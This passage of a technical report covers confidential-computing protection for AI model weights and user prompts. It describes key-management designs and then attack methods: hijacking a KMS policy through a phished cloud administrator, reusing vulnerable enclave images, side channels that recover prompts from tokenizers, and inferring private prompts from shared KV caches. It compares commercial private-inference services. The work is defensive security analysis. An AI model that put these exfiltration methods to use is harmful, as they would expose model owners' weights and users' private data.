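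This is harder to operate than ordinary TLS because each server has its own key. The user's software has to choose a server before it encrypts anything, and if that server fails, the software has to start again with another. A provider could avoid this by giving every server the same private key, but it would take the same risk as Secret Network did with its master key. Temporary keys also prevent someone who recorded the traffic from decrypting it by breaking into the TEE after it has deleted its private key.

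Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a version in which the user encrypts the prompt through a KMS that lets only an attested TEE decrypt it. This is convenient for documents that stay in storage between requests, but whoever controls the KMS may be able to read them. Encrypting only the live connection would leave cached prompts and retrieved documents readable on disk, so they need one of the two protections.

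The design that Anthropic outlined in 2025 lies between these arrangements. The API server, which splits prompts into tokens, encrypts them again before passing them to the inference server. The inference server handles only ciphertext until a small trusted program, the loader, decrypts the request and passes it to the accelerator. Administrators of the inference server can't read the prompt, but the API server can, so users' privacy depends equally on how Anthropic protects the API server. Anthropic acknowledges this and describes the design as early research.

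### Who controls the keys

The KMS can release the weights to anyone its policy allows, so its location matters as much as the quality of the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Location of the KMS | Who could still obtain the weights without breaking a TEE | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | The cloud provider, or anyone who can edit the key policy | Trusting the provider and every powerful account |
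| A machine run by the model owner | The owner's KMS administrators, or someone who breaks into that machine | Building a secure KMS that checks reports correctly |
| Inside a TEE | Nobody through ordinary administrator rights | Keeping the keys available after a restart |

The cloud provider's KMS is the easiest to use and may already support checking attestation reports. However, the provider runs both the KMS and the storage that holds the encrypted weights, so the model owner is again trusting the company that the TEE was supposed to exclude. Running the KMS on the owner's own machine takes the provider out of key management but requires a connection over an outside network and a good deal of engineering. In either location, someone can still change the key-release policy. NVIDIA states that its protection does not cover a compromised key-release administrator, and its reference design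 gives that administrator no access to the host or the VM by default.

A KMS inside a TEE can create its keys there and never release them to a person. But restarting the TEE erases the keys from its memory, and some products give it no permanent storage of its own. The operator can run several copies that attest to each other and share the keys, but if all of them stop at once, the keys are lost.

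Even if the KMS runs in a TEE, someone must decide who may change its rules. Every update to the inference software has a new measurement, so a fixed list of hashes would soon lock out the owner's servers. The KMS could instead accept any image with a valid signature from the development team. Anyone with the signing key could then approve a program that sends the weights to an outside address, so attackers would target that key. Anthropic's loader accepts only programs signed by a build server, which is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

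### A stolen administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which an attacker obtains a model without attacking the hardware. A company keeps its encrypted weights in Amazon's S3 storage and its keys in Amazon's KMS, under a policy that allows decryption only for a Nitro enclave with the right measurement. The attacker tricks one of the company's cloud administrators into giving up a password and a login code.

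The attacker uses the administrator's rights to find and copy the encrypted weights and look up which key protects them. They then add a line to the key policy that allows decryption from an account they control. The KMS unwraps the data key for that account, as the new policy allows, and the attacker decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer. The enclaves keep running, and their attestation reports remain correct.

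The change to the policy would appear in the KMS logs, but perhaps too late, since copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection takes only about 13 minutes. A better defense is to prevent any one person from changing the policy alone and delay each change so that others can stop it. RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights, recommends approval by at least two people for sensitive code. For stronger protection, it suggests waiting at least 24 hours before changes to code that gives access to the weights. The same rules make sense for key policies, if the administrator can't turn them off.

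This attack would reveal prompts encrypted through the KMS, but not prompts that users had encrypted to a TEE's temporary key, because the KMS never has the private key.

### Withdrawing access from old images

A key policy can also be too permissive if it still accepts old software that is no longer safe. Suppose version 7 of an inference image has a flaw, like the video flaw in vLLM, that lets a malicious request run commands inside the TEE. The developers release version 8 and add its measurement to the policy, but they leave version 7 on the list in case they need to roll back.

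An attacker who controls a host can now start version 7 on genuine hardware. The report is accurate and the measurement is on the list, so the KMS sends the data key. The attacker then sends the malicious request, takes over the program and copies the key or the weights out of the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The attack works even if the company shut down its last version 7 server months ago, because the attacker needs only a copy of the image. Companies often publish their images so that others can check them.

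The owner therefore has to remove the old measurement from the policy as soon as the replacement works. A serious flaw may justify removing it earlier, although old servers that restart then couldn't load the model. Users' software also has to reject the old version.

Withdrawal only stops future releases of the key. A server that already has the weights in memory can keep running, and a hostile host might refuse to shut it down. The owner could require each TEE to renew its permission every few hours and erase the weights if the KMS denies renewal or doesn't respond, since the host can block the connection. The TEE also needs a clock that the host can't set back. These precautions don't help once an attacker has taken over the flawed program, because the attacker can make it skip the erasure.

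If the data key may have leaked, the owner should re-encrypt the weights with a new key. This protects the weights from a thief who has the old key but no copy of the old files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using one KMS key for too many copies of a model. Separate keys let the owner cut off one customer or data centre without stopping the others, but losing a single copy is still just as serious.

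### Offline keys and stolen ciphertext

A server needs the data key only while it loads the model. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS disconnected by default and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. While the KMS is disconnected, an attacker with a stolen administrator password can't request the key from it.

This suits a small group of servers that run for months. If a service has 1,000 servers that each restart once a week, at evenly spread times, one server needs the key about every ten minutes, and the KMS would hardly ever be offline. The operator could group planned restarts into a few supervised sessions, but servers that crash between sessions would have to wait. Logging each use of the key is worthwhile in either case, because a request that matches no planned start deserves investigation.

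Encrypted weights are still worth stealing because a thief can keep them until someone breaks into the KMS or finds a way to break the encryption. Security engineers call this a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack. AES with a 256-bit key should withstand a future quantum computer, but the public-key methods that many systems use to send the data key are more vulnerable. A host that recorded the key exchange along with the encrypted weights might recover the temporary private key years later, then use it to recover the data key and decrypt the model. Public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers reduce this risk, but they can't protect exchanges already made without them.

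How much this matters depends on how long the secret keeps its value. Model weights may be worth much less after a few years, when better models are available, though a model with dangerous abilities would remain dangerous. A prompt containing medical details could embarrass someone for the rest of their life.

### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

SL4 and SL5 are the two highest of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 study. SL4 is meant to withstand standard operations by leading state groups, which RAND assumes involve about 100 specialists with a year and $10 million. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

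At SL4, the study asks for confidential computing "when available", with three conditions:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be created in the TEE and stored only there.
- The TEE must run only signed code that someone has audited in advance, and that code may output nothing except the model's response.

The condition on keys effectively requires the KMS to run inside a TEE, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note.

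In addition to a TEE, RAND's SL4 requires hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected system, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. At four bytes per token, the whole system could send out about 400 tokens per second, which is not much more than a single B300 produced in Verma and Drean's tests. RAND says the right limit needs more research, and an operator could build several protected systems. Even so, a limit like this would be much harder for a popular chat service to meet than the conditions on the TEE.

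At SL5, the weights must stay either in a completely isolated network or in a specialised device modelled on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that companies use to guard their most important keys. The device would store both the weights and their keys. It would permit only inference and limited fine-tuning, and its hardware would enforce those limits even against validly signed code. RAND also requires that lost keys be impossible to recover by any other route. It calls for a tamperproof enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which must be an error because the standard has only four levels.

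In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 unattainable. It revised the study that June without changing these demands. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 and presents its own framework for protecting research ideas as an extension of the original, not a replacement. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 detailed controls for that level.

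RAND has become more optimistic about SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that operators could build now with proven technology, including data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. A commercial service that patches its software every week would be hard to run in one.

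### How current hardware compares

| RAND's demand | Level | Current Intel and AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against physical attack | SL4 | Not met |
| Key created and kept in the TEE | SL4 | Possible, but the operator has to build it |
| Only audited, signed code | SL4 | Partly met, since much of the GPU's software is closed |
| Weights stored only in the TEE | SL5 | Not met, since servers load them from ordinary storage |
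| Hardware that permits only inference and limited fine-tuning | SL5 | Not met |
| Tamperproof enclosure | SL5 | Not met |

The clearest shortfall is in protection against physical attacks, as DDRop showed. Newer hardware narrows it somewhat. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection between the processors and GPUs in its rack. That should help against someone who taps the wires between chips, but encryption alone doesn't guarantee freshness or stop someone from opening a chip.

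*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) develops RAND's highest security level into a draft standard for AI companies. It calls for each accelerator to hold its own keys and control access to its own memory. Weights would then pass through the processor encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt them. This would remove the processor, which has a record of successful attacks against it, from the trusted computing base. The paper notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell doesn't work this way, because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the processor.

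An accelerator that protects itself would still have to control which operations the host can request. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a host could combine individually approved operations to extract data. For example, inference normally includes multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. If the host can choose a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and can see the result, it learns one row of the matrix. It can recover the whole matrix by repeating this for each position. Their draft suggests that the firmware accept only approved sequences of operations, or that developers merge the steps into larger programs and check that these leak nothing. They also urge AI companies to approach chipmakers early, since such features take years to develop.

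### Copies outside the TEE

None of these measures protects a copy of the weights kept elsewhere. Most developers train a model outside a TEE and encrypt it only when it is ready to deploy, so plaintext weights exist before the KMS can protect them. Training also produces checkpoints, saved copies that let engineers resume after a failure, and late checkpoints may be almost as valuable as the finished model. Backups and researchers' servers may hold more copies. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights.

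A lower-precision copy of a model's weights can be nearly as useful to a thief as the original. RAND advises companies to assume that someone will steal weights rounded to 4 bits each, because models can still perform decently at that precision. The 4-bit copy is a quarter the size of a 16-bit original and therefore needs the same protection.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer two ways to deal with copies of the weights on training servers. The developer can harden the servers and destroy the unencrypted copies as soon as it has encrypted the model for deployment. This is simpler, but it leaves the weights exposed throughout training, and the developer has to find every copy. The developer can instead train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights before they leave, so that even its own staff never have direct access. That would require confidential hardware across the whole training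 cluster, and researchers could examine the model only through approved programs.

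## What a hostile host can still learn or change through shared hardware

Even if a key server rejects every outdated or debug-mode machine, it can still release secrets to a server whose host learns a good deal about them. The host decides when the confidential VM runs, supplies its memory and shares a processor with it, all of which give the host some information about what the VM is doing. Flaws in the shared hardware have occasionally also let the host interfere with the VM.

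### Why isolation leaves traces

The memory addresses a program reads often depend on its data. For example, software that looks up a word in a table reads the part of the table that holds that word, so anyone who sees which part it reads can work out the word. Encryption hides the table's contents but not where the program reads.

Page faults show the host roughly where in memory a VM is working. A page fault interrupts a program that tries to use a page without a valid translation, and the hypervisor normally responds by supplying the memory. Under TDX, the hypervisor can't edit a VM's private page tables, but it can ask the TDX module to block a page temporarily, which it needs to do when moving a running VM to another server. The VM stops when it next uses that page, and the module gives the hypervisor the page's address. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) used this function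 to record the order in which a VM visited its pages. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can cause similar faults by removing permissions from its own nested page tables.

The processor's caches give a finer picture than a list of 4,096-byte pages because they hold data in 64-byte lines. A host that reads a VM's line gets only TDX's fixed pattern, but the time the read takes depends on how the VM has used the line. On one Xeon, the read took about 350 clock ticks if the VM had not used the line, over 150 more if the VM had read it, and longer still if the VM had written to it. The host can measure this from any core.

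Hornetz and colleagues found two more signals that reveal use of a single cache line. One relies on TSX, a processor feature that cancels a group of memory operations if another program interferes with them. The other relies on an instruction that puts a core to sleep until something uses a chosen address. All three Xeon generations they tested were affected, including Xeon 6.

### Running a VM one instruction at a time

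The host also controls the timer that interrupts a VM so that other software can run. In single-stepping, it sets the timer so short that the VM executes only one instruction before the host regains control. The VM's registers stay encrypted, but the host can take a measurement after every instruction.

Suppose a program executes five instructions when a secret bit is 0 and six when it is 1. The extra instruction takes less than a nanosecond, so normal variations in timing would hide it. But a host that single-steps the program, interrupting it after each instruction, can learn the bit by counting the interrupts. It can also check the cache after each interrupt to learn the order of reads within a loop, which would otherwise be hard to determine.

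Intel built a countermeasure into TDX. Each time the VM stopped, the TDX module checked whether the VM had executed at least two instructions or at least 4,096 ticks of a fixed-rate clock had passed. If neither was true, the module ran the VM for a random number of further instructions before returning control to the hypervisor.

In *TDXdown*, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024) got around the countermeasure by slowing the processor core, which the hypervisor is allowed to do. The clock kept its normal rate, so even one instruction took longer than 4,096 ticks and the countermeasure never started. They also found that each of the countermeasure's extra steps left a trace in the cache. By counting these traces, a method they called StumbleStepping, they could tell how many instructions the VM had executed.

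Both methods recovered ECDSA private keys. Small differences in the number of instructions revealed some leading bits of k, the secret number used to create each signature, and with enough signatures the researchers could reconstruct the key.

Intel fixed the flaw behind the first method in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. In its *TDXDown* (2024) announcement, Intel rated the flaw's severity at 2.5 out of 10 and attributed the leaked keys to the cryptographic libraries. Intel did not fix StumbleStepping, which it considers outside the countermeasure's scope, but OpenSSL and wolfSSL changed their code.

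The next year, *TDXploit*, by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, brought single-stepping back. The improved countermeasure still ran the VM for a random number of instructions, but all VMs on a core shared the random number generator's state. By running their own VM on the victim's core, the researchers could work out this state and predict how many instructions the victim would run. Their stepping was more than 99.99% accurate, better than without the countermeasure. Combined with a cache attack, it needed a single run to reveal the secret used to generate one-time login codes.

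Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, so following a million instructions would take about an hour. That is fast enough to follow a short cryptographic routine but far too slow to follow a language model. Hornetz and colleagues note that a simple time limit could detect the delay, and that Intel has announced plans for another fix.

### Prompts recovered from the tokenizer

TDXRay uses page faults rather than single-stepping to stop the VM at useful moments, then checks the cache. This method is fast enough to follow a tokenizer while it processes a prompt.

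A tokenizer looks up the number that stands for each piece of text. The one in llama.cpp, a widely used inference program, keeps its vocabulary in thousands of short lists. It calculates which list should contain a piece of text, then searches that list entry by entry until it finds a match. The entries it reads therefore reveal the text.

For Llama 3.2, the 128,256 vocabulary entries fill 2,175 pages, at about 59 per page. Page faults alone would leave the host with dozens of candidate tokens at each step. A page has 64 cache lines, so the cache signal usually narrows these to one or a few.

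The host first has to find where the entries are in the VM's memory by sending its own prompts and watching the result. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2, and the locations remain valid until the program restarts. Once they had the locations, Hornetz and colleagues needed to observe each victim's prompt only once.

They tried to recover 500 questions from a public dataset and 500 invented personal profiles. For the questions, they scored each attempt as

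similarity = 1 − d / max(|P|, |P′|)

where P is the original prompt, P′ is the recovered text, the bars mean length in characters, and d is the number of single-character edits that would turn one into the other.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Social Security number recovered, profiles | 90.8% | 99.8% |
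| Full credit card details recovered, profiles | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The scores for questions were calculated after a small language model removed fragments left over from the tokenizer's search. The card and Social Security numbers appeared verbatim in the raw output. Observing a question while the tokenizer processed it took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 milliseconds with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

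These tests ran the models on the processor. Moving them to a confidential GPU would not stop the attack, because tokenizing normally stays on the processor. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Companies that adapt a public model usually keep its public vocabulary, so encrypting the weights doesn't protect their users. Keeping the vocabulary secret would block the attack in the form tested.

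The experiment's main limit is its size, since the VM had a single core. A production server that tokenizes many prompts at once would produce a messier record, and the tests don't measure how much accuracy would fall. In November 2025, the researchers notified Intel and several companies that offer or develop confidential AI services, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

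The signals were also tested on a standard benchmark, an old version of AES that OpenSSL disables by default. The best signal revealed part of the first key byte in all 1,000 runs. This is good evidence that the signal is clean, but the result doesn't threaten ordinary modern encryption.

### Whether developers can remove the leaks

Intel and AMD both exclude this kind of side channel from the protections they promise. In its notice on *TDXRay* (2026), AMD classes all the techniques as known and out of scope, and recommends constant-time algorithms. A constant-time program executes the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses regardless of its secret data, so observing them doesn't reveal that data.

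This is standard practice for cryptographic code, which is short and changes slowly. *SNPeek* (2025), a study of side channels on AMD's confidential VMs, found that developers of larger applications lack good ways to measure leaks, and that existing defenses are either too specialised or too slow.

Keeping a tokenizer's memory accesses from revealing its input seems manageable. Hornetz and colleagues put Llama's vocabulary in a data-oblivious map, a table designed so that lookups can't be told apart by their memory accesses. Lookups took between 53 and 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but each took only microseconds. At 10 microseconds per token, an 8,192-token prompt would need about 0.08 seconds, much less than the model usually needs to write its answer.

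The map works better if entries are short, but limiting them to 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 vocabulary entries. Those entries account for only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text. The test covered table lookups on a desktop processor, so a complete tokenizer in a confidential VM could be slower. *OTRO* (2026) proposes an oblivious tokenizer based on a different data structure.

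In the inference engine, ordinary matrix multiplication is already close to constant-time, because it reads all the weights in the same order for every prompt. The steps before and after it are less regular. A model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, and Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used cache traces to recover both the input and the output of models running on a local machine. To produce readable output, the program converts token numbers back to text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) demonstrates an attack on that step, including against the agent system OpenClaw. The attackers in these two studies did not control a hypervisor, but a hostile host could probably look for the same patterns. Hornetz and colleagues say their method could also extend to the model's answers.

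Optimisations that skip work are harder to fix. Some servers save time and memory by loading only the parts of a model that they expect a given token to need, so what they load depends on the token. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes how a host can extract tokens from such a system in a confidential VM by watching which pages it uses, when it asks for more memory and which disk sectors it reads. A constant-time version would have to load everything for every token and lose the savings.

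Constant-time code may not prevent leaks on older AMD chips. *SNPeek* found leaks even from a constant-time oblivious memory system, because the host could watch the ciphertext change. According to AMD's *SNPeek* notice (2026), Zen 5 processors can hide the ciphertext from the host and give each VM its own performance counters.

Preventing these leaks is a reasonable demand on the maintainers of a cryptographic library, but less so on every company that installs an inference program, since confidential VMs are attractive largely because existing software runs in them unchanged. Hornetz and colleagues argue that Intel should change the hardware too. A VM could forbid the host to block its pages, and the cache could treat lines with different key numbers as separate, which would remove two of their cache signals. Until then, software in the VM could watch for unusual numbers of page faults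 and cache misses.

Some operators accept the risk instead. T-Time, another attack on TDX, measures the time between page faults. In *T-time attack analysis*, on Flashbots' forum, an operator concludes that the attack does not directly affect its products because it trusts its cloud providers not to misuse the hypervisor. It also plans to check that its code handles secrets in constant time. Trusting the providers may be a sensible business decision, but TDX was supposed to remove the need to trust the host.

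### StackWarp changes what a VM does

StackWarp lets a hostile host alter a VM's execution. Programs use a part of memory called the stack to store temporary values and the addresses they return to after finishing a function. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. If the pointer moves by even a few bytes, the program may read the wrong value or continue at the wrong instruction.

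AMD's processors speed up changes to the stack pointer with a circuit called the stack engine, which an undocumented control bit turns on and off. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT, or hyperthreading), two programs run on one core at the same time and share this bit. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al., 2026) found that the processor doesn't properly coordinate changes to the bit between the two programs, so a hypervisor can flip it and shift the stack pointer of a confidential VM on the same core by a predictable amount.

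The researchers used this to bypass an OpenSSH password check, gain administrator rights through the sudo command and run their own code in a VM's kernel. They also recovered an RSA private key, which according to The Hacker News took a single faulty signature. RSA software often saves time by calculating a signature separately for the two secret primes p and q, whose product n is public. If only the part for q goes wrong, the faulty signature s satisfies

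gcd(sᵉ − m, n) = p

where m is the number being signed, e is the public exponent and gcd is the greatest common divisor. Anyone who knows s and m can then find p and calculate the private key.

The attacker needs administrator control of the hypervisor and a machine with hyperthreading enabled. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected. All generations from Zen 1 to Zen 5 have the control bit, but AMD says the 7001 and 7002 series are not affected, presumably because they don't support SEV-SNP.

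AMD released new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside the processor, in July 2025, six months before the public announcement. It has also published minimum microcode versions for the 7003, 9004 and 9005 series, which a verifier can check against the attestation report. AMD rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on another. Both scores again seem low.

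Ruiyi Zhang advises operators to install the updates, check whether hyperthreading is on, and plan to turn it off temporarily for VMs that most need protection from tampering. Customers can't turn hyperthreading off themselves, but SEV-SNP's guest policy lets them refuse to run on a machine that has it enabled. Disabling it would not stop TDXRay on Intel's processors, because the host can check the cache either from the VM's own core after each page fault or from another core.

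### Skyfall reads leftover data

Skyfall, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in November 2026, takes data directly from a processor's cache. It builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws in AMD processors from 2025 that can leak data through the timing of instructions.

The smallest cache in a core can hold a line in any of several places. AMD's processors guess the place from a short hash of the line's address, then check the full address and discard a wrong guess. Two addresses can share a hash, so a program may briefly use someone else's data before the processor corrects the guess, and this can affect timing. *SKYFALL* reports that AMD's chips also make these hashes from physical and internal addresses. An attacker can therefore choose an address of their own whose hash matches that of protected data.

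The data must be in the cache at the time. According to The Hacker News, the hypervisor can arrange this by deliberately making a VM fail to start. When the start fails, the processor has already loaded part of the VM's saved state into the cache, and it skips the usual cleanup.

The team recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To get the key, they changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't make that change without altering the VM's measurement, but the researchers say single-stepping could stop the VM at the same moment. Skyfall can also read some of a VM's memory, within narrow limits.

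The attack requires control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS, and the researchers demonstrated it on EPYC server processors. AMD lists microcode dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. A verifier can probably require the new microcode, as it can for StackWarp.

### Prompts, weights and keys

These attacks threaten prompts more directly than weights because a tokenizer's memory accesses depend on the prompt, while ordinary matrix multiplication accesses the same addresses regardless of the weights' values.

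*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes a controlled-channel attack, which recovers a neural network's weights from page faults that the host provokes and records. The attack targets activation functions, the simple non-linear calculations between a network's layers. Some implementations use different code or data for different inputs, and the page faults can reveal which was used. A large language model normally computes these functions on the GPU, so the attack doesn't carry over easily to the servers that hold the most valuable weights.

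For those servers, the more realistic danger is theft of the data key, which passes through the processor when the model loads.

| Finding | Prompts | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Recovered | Not exposed |
| *SparSEEty* | Tokens recovered | Not exposed |
| TDXdown and TDXploit | Not shown, but keys and login secrets recovered | Not shown |
| *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* | Not shown | Recovered from a neural network |
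| StackWarp | Not shown, but kernel control would expose them | Not shown, but kernel control could expose them |
| Skyfall | Not shown | Not shown, but a stolen data key would expose them |

### What streamed answers reveal

An observer can learn about an answer from encrypted traffic even if the processor leaks nothing. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. AES-GCM hides the text but not its length, because the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a fixed amount. If a service sends one token per message, a message with "yes" is ten bytes shorter than one with "unfortunately". A long series of these lengths narrows down what the answer could be.

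The host can see these messages leave the server, as can anyone monitoring the network between the server and the user. The host can also see the sizes of messages between the VM and the GPU, where some headers are unencrypted.

Timing adds information, because speculative decoding tends to deliver predictable text in bursts and unusual text more slowly. In 2024, Carlini and Nasr studied how such speedups affect response times and concluded, as quoted by Hornetz and colleagues, that someone passively watching the network can learn limited information, such as the topic of a conversation. That is much less than TDXRay recovers, but the observer needs no access to the server. Neither lengths nor timing exposes the model's weights.

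A service can hide token lengths by padding every message to the same size. If tokens average 4 bytes and the service pads each to 32, a 512-token answer grows from about 2 kilobytes to 16, which hardly matters on a modern connection. Hiding the timing is more noticeable to users. The service could send a fixed-size group of tokens every half second, but the answer would appear in jumps. Its approximate total length would also still be visible unless the service added empty messages at the end.

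### Guessing other users' prompts from a shared cache

Prompt caches create a leak that any customer might exploit. As a model processes a prompt, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token and reuses them for every later token. Many servers store these in a key-value (KV) cache. If another prompt starts with the same text, the server can reuse the stored numbers and begin answering sooner.

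When customers share a cache, one of them can infer from a fast response that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Spill The Beans* (2025) cites work by Song and colleagues, who measured response times to detect such matches and reconstruct private prompts and system instructions (the hidden text a company puts before each user's message). It also cites a similar attack by Zheng and colleagues, who varied their guesses and compared the delays.

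The danger is that an attacker can check a guess in parts. Ten unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10⁵⁰ combinations, too many to try. If the server reveals a match after each token, the attacker needs at most 100,000 guesses per token, or a million in all, and far fewer with a language model to suggest likely words. Reusing the cache only in blocks of 16 tokens makes this much harder, because the attacker has to guess a whole block correctly before seeing any difference.

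Confidential hardware doesn't prevent this attack, because the cache is inside the TEE and the approved software is working as designed. The service can give each customer a separate cache, but it then has to repeat work when different customers send the same text. It can safely share the cached start of a prompt if that text is public, such as published system instructions. Users can't see whether a server shares its cache between customers, so whoever reviews the measured code also has to check the cache settings.

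## How existing AI services rely on confidential hardware

Few users will check a measurement or a cache setting themselves. They choose a service, and its operator decides which hardware to use, how much of the software to publish and which outsiders may examine it.

Apple, Google and Meta each built a service for phone features. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device, Google's Private AI Compute does the same for some of Google's phone features, and Meta's Private Processing runs AI on WhatsApp messages. Businesses can buy similar protection on NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service in which Cohere runs models on machines reserved for a single customer. Tinfoil serves open models and customers' own models, but not closed ones such as GPT-5 or Claude.

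### Five services compared

The five services provide the three hardware properties in different ways:

| Service | Hardware | Protected memory | Debugging | Proof of the running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own server chips | Apple's restricted operating system runs the whole server | No remote shell or debugging tools | The chip signs measurements, and the user's device checks them against a public log |
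| Google Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP processors and Google's TPU chips | SEV-SNP on the processor, Google's own design on the TPU | No shell access to the TPU machines | Google's own attestation system |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Confidential VM and GPU | No remote shell | The user's device checks the report against Cloudflare's log |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Confidential VM and GPU | Processor reports show the debug setting | Intel Trust Authority checks the reports, and the customer's software checks the result |
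| Tinfoil | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Confidential VM and GPU | Tinfoil's client software rejects debug mode | The client compares the report with a public log |

Apple's design is the least typical. Apple's operating system runs the whole server and accepts only code that Apple has signed, so there is no untrusted hypervisor to keep out. This protects users from an intruder or a curious administrator, but the protection comes from Apple's software as much as from its chip.

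The services also differ in how much outsiders can check:

| Service | Who can check the software | Who users still have to trust | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Anyone can inspect the images, but outsiders can't fully rebuild them | Apple, as chip designer, certifier and operator | Researchers can run the images in a test environment |
| Google | Outsiders can't inspect the code or binaries | Google and AMD | NCC Group |
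| Meta | Eligible researchers can inspect binaries but can't fully rebuild them | Meta's build process, AMD, NVIDIA and Cloudflare | Trail of Bits and NCC Group |
| Cohere | Anyone, for the VM image and containers | The chipmakers, Intel's attestation service and the suppliers of closed firmware | None named in its *Security Model* |
| Tinfoil | Anyone, including by rebuilding the VM image | The chipmakers, and GitHub for customers who don't rebuild | SOC 2 Type II examination |

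*OpenPcc* calls Apple's guarantees questionable because Apple both operates the service and controls the root of trust. Apple issues the certificates that identify genuine servers, so in principle it could certify a machine that reports false measurements. The paper makes the same criticism of Google, although its summary table rates Google as fully separating the two roles. The criticism seems right for the TPUs, since AMD certifies only the CPUs.

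Cohere and Tinfoil avoid this problem by using chips from independent manufacturers, but anyone can buy these chips and try to extract their keys, as TEE.fail did. Apple doesn't sell its Private Cloud Compute servers, so an attacker would have to steal one, but independent researchers can't take one apart either. Customers who mainly fear the operator are probably better off with independent chipmakers, while Apple's approach may suit those who mainly fear outsiders.

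Cohere lists itself among the parties that customers don't have to trust, but this holds only if somebody competent reviews the open-source image and its container policy. Some of the firmware and virtual devices underneath are closed source. Tinfoil's customers can lose their protection by accident. Tinfoil warns that an application skips the attestation check if it connects to the service directly, without the client software.

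### What outside reviewers found

Trail of Bits' audit of Meta's system is the most revealing public review of these services. Besides the flaws in environment variables and ACPI tables, the auditors found that Meta's attestation reports didn't include a nonce from the user's device. An attacker who had physically extracted a server's private key could have replayed that key's old attestation report to impersonate the server inside Meta's network. Meta has since fixed this. The auditors also rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem, which Meta has only partly fixed.

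NCC Group's review of Google's service found that timing could sometimes reveal who had sent a request, even though the request had passed through a server meant to hide the sender. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users obscures the pattern. NCC Group also concluded that Google had limited the exposure of users' data well, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. This exception is large because the technology is meant to protect data from the provider.

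Tinfoil has completed a SOC 2 Type II examination, in which an auditor checks whether a company followed its own security controls over a period of time. This is useful evidence about how Tinfoil runs its business, but the auditor doesn't look for flaws in the protected software.

### Guarded buildings and inspected servers

Because current processors can't withstand an interposer attack, operators have to keep attackers away from the machines. Apple has described the most thorough precautions. During manufacturing, it takes X-ray and optical images of each circuit board and compares them with reference images to find added or altered parts. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Apple inspects the server again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process, before issuing the certificate that lets the server receive requests.

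This helps with two weaknesses of ordinary attestation. The inspection should reveal a board added during shipping, and a key from a server Apple never certified is useless.

Apple also takes new images of a sample of servers after deployment, but a sample can easily miss one altered machine. If Apple inspected a random 1% of its servers each month, a server altered after installation would have an 11% chance of being inspected within a year.

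Cohere and Tinfoil have less control because they depend on cloud companies to guard the data centers. Cohere's list of remaining risks includes attacks that need "deep physical access", such as power analysis and invasive chip probing, but DDRop needs neither technique. Tinfoil calls hardware attacks the most credible threat to confidential computing and cites TEE.fail, but it adds that public attacks generally require physical access and significant resources. The point about resources is out of date because DDRop uses cheap parts.

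### Relays that hide who sent a request

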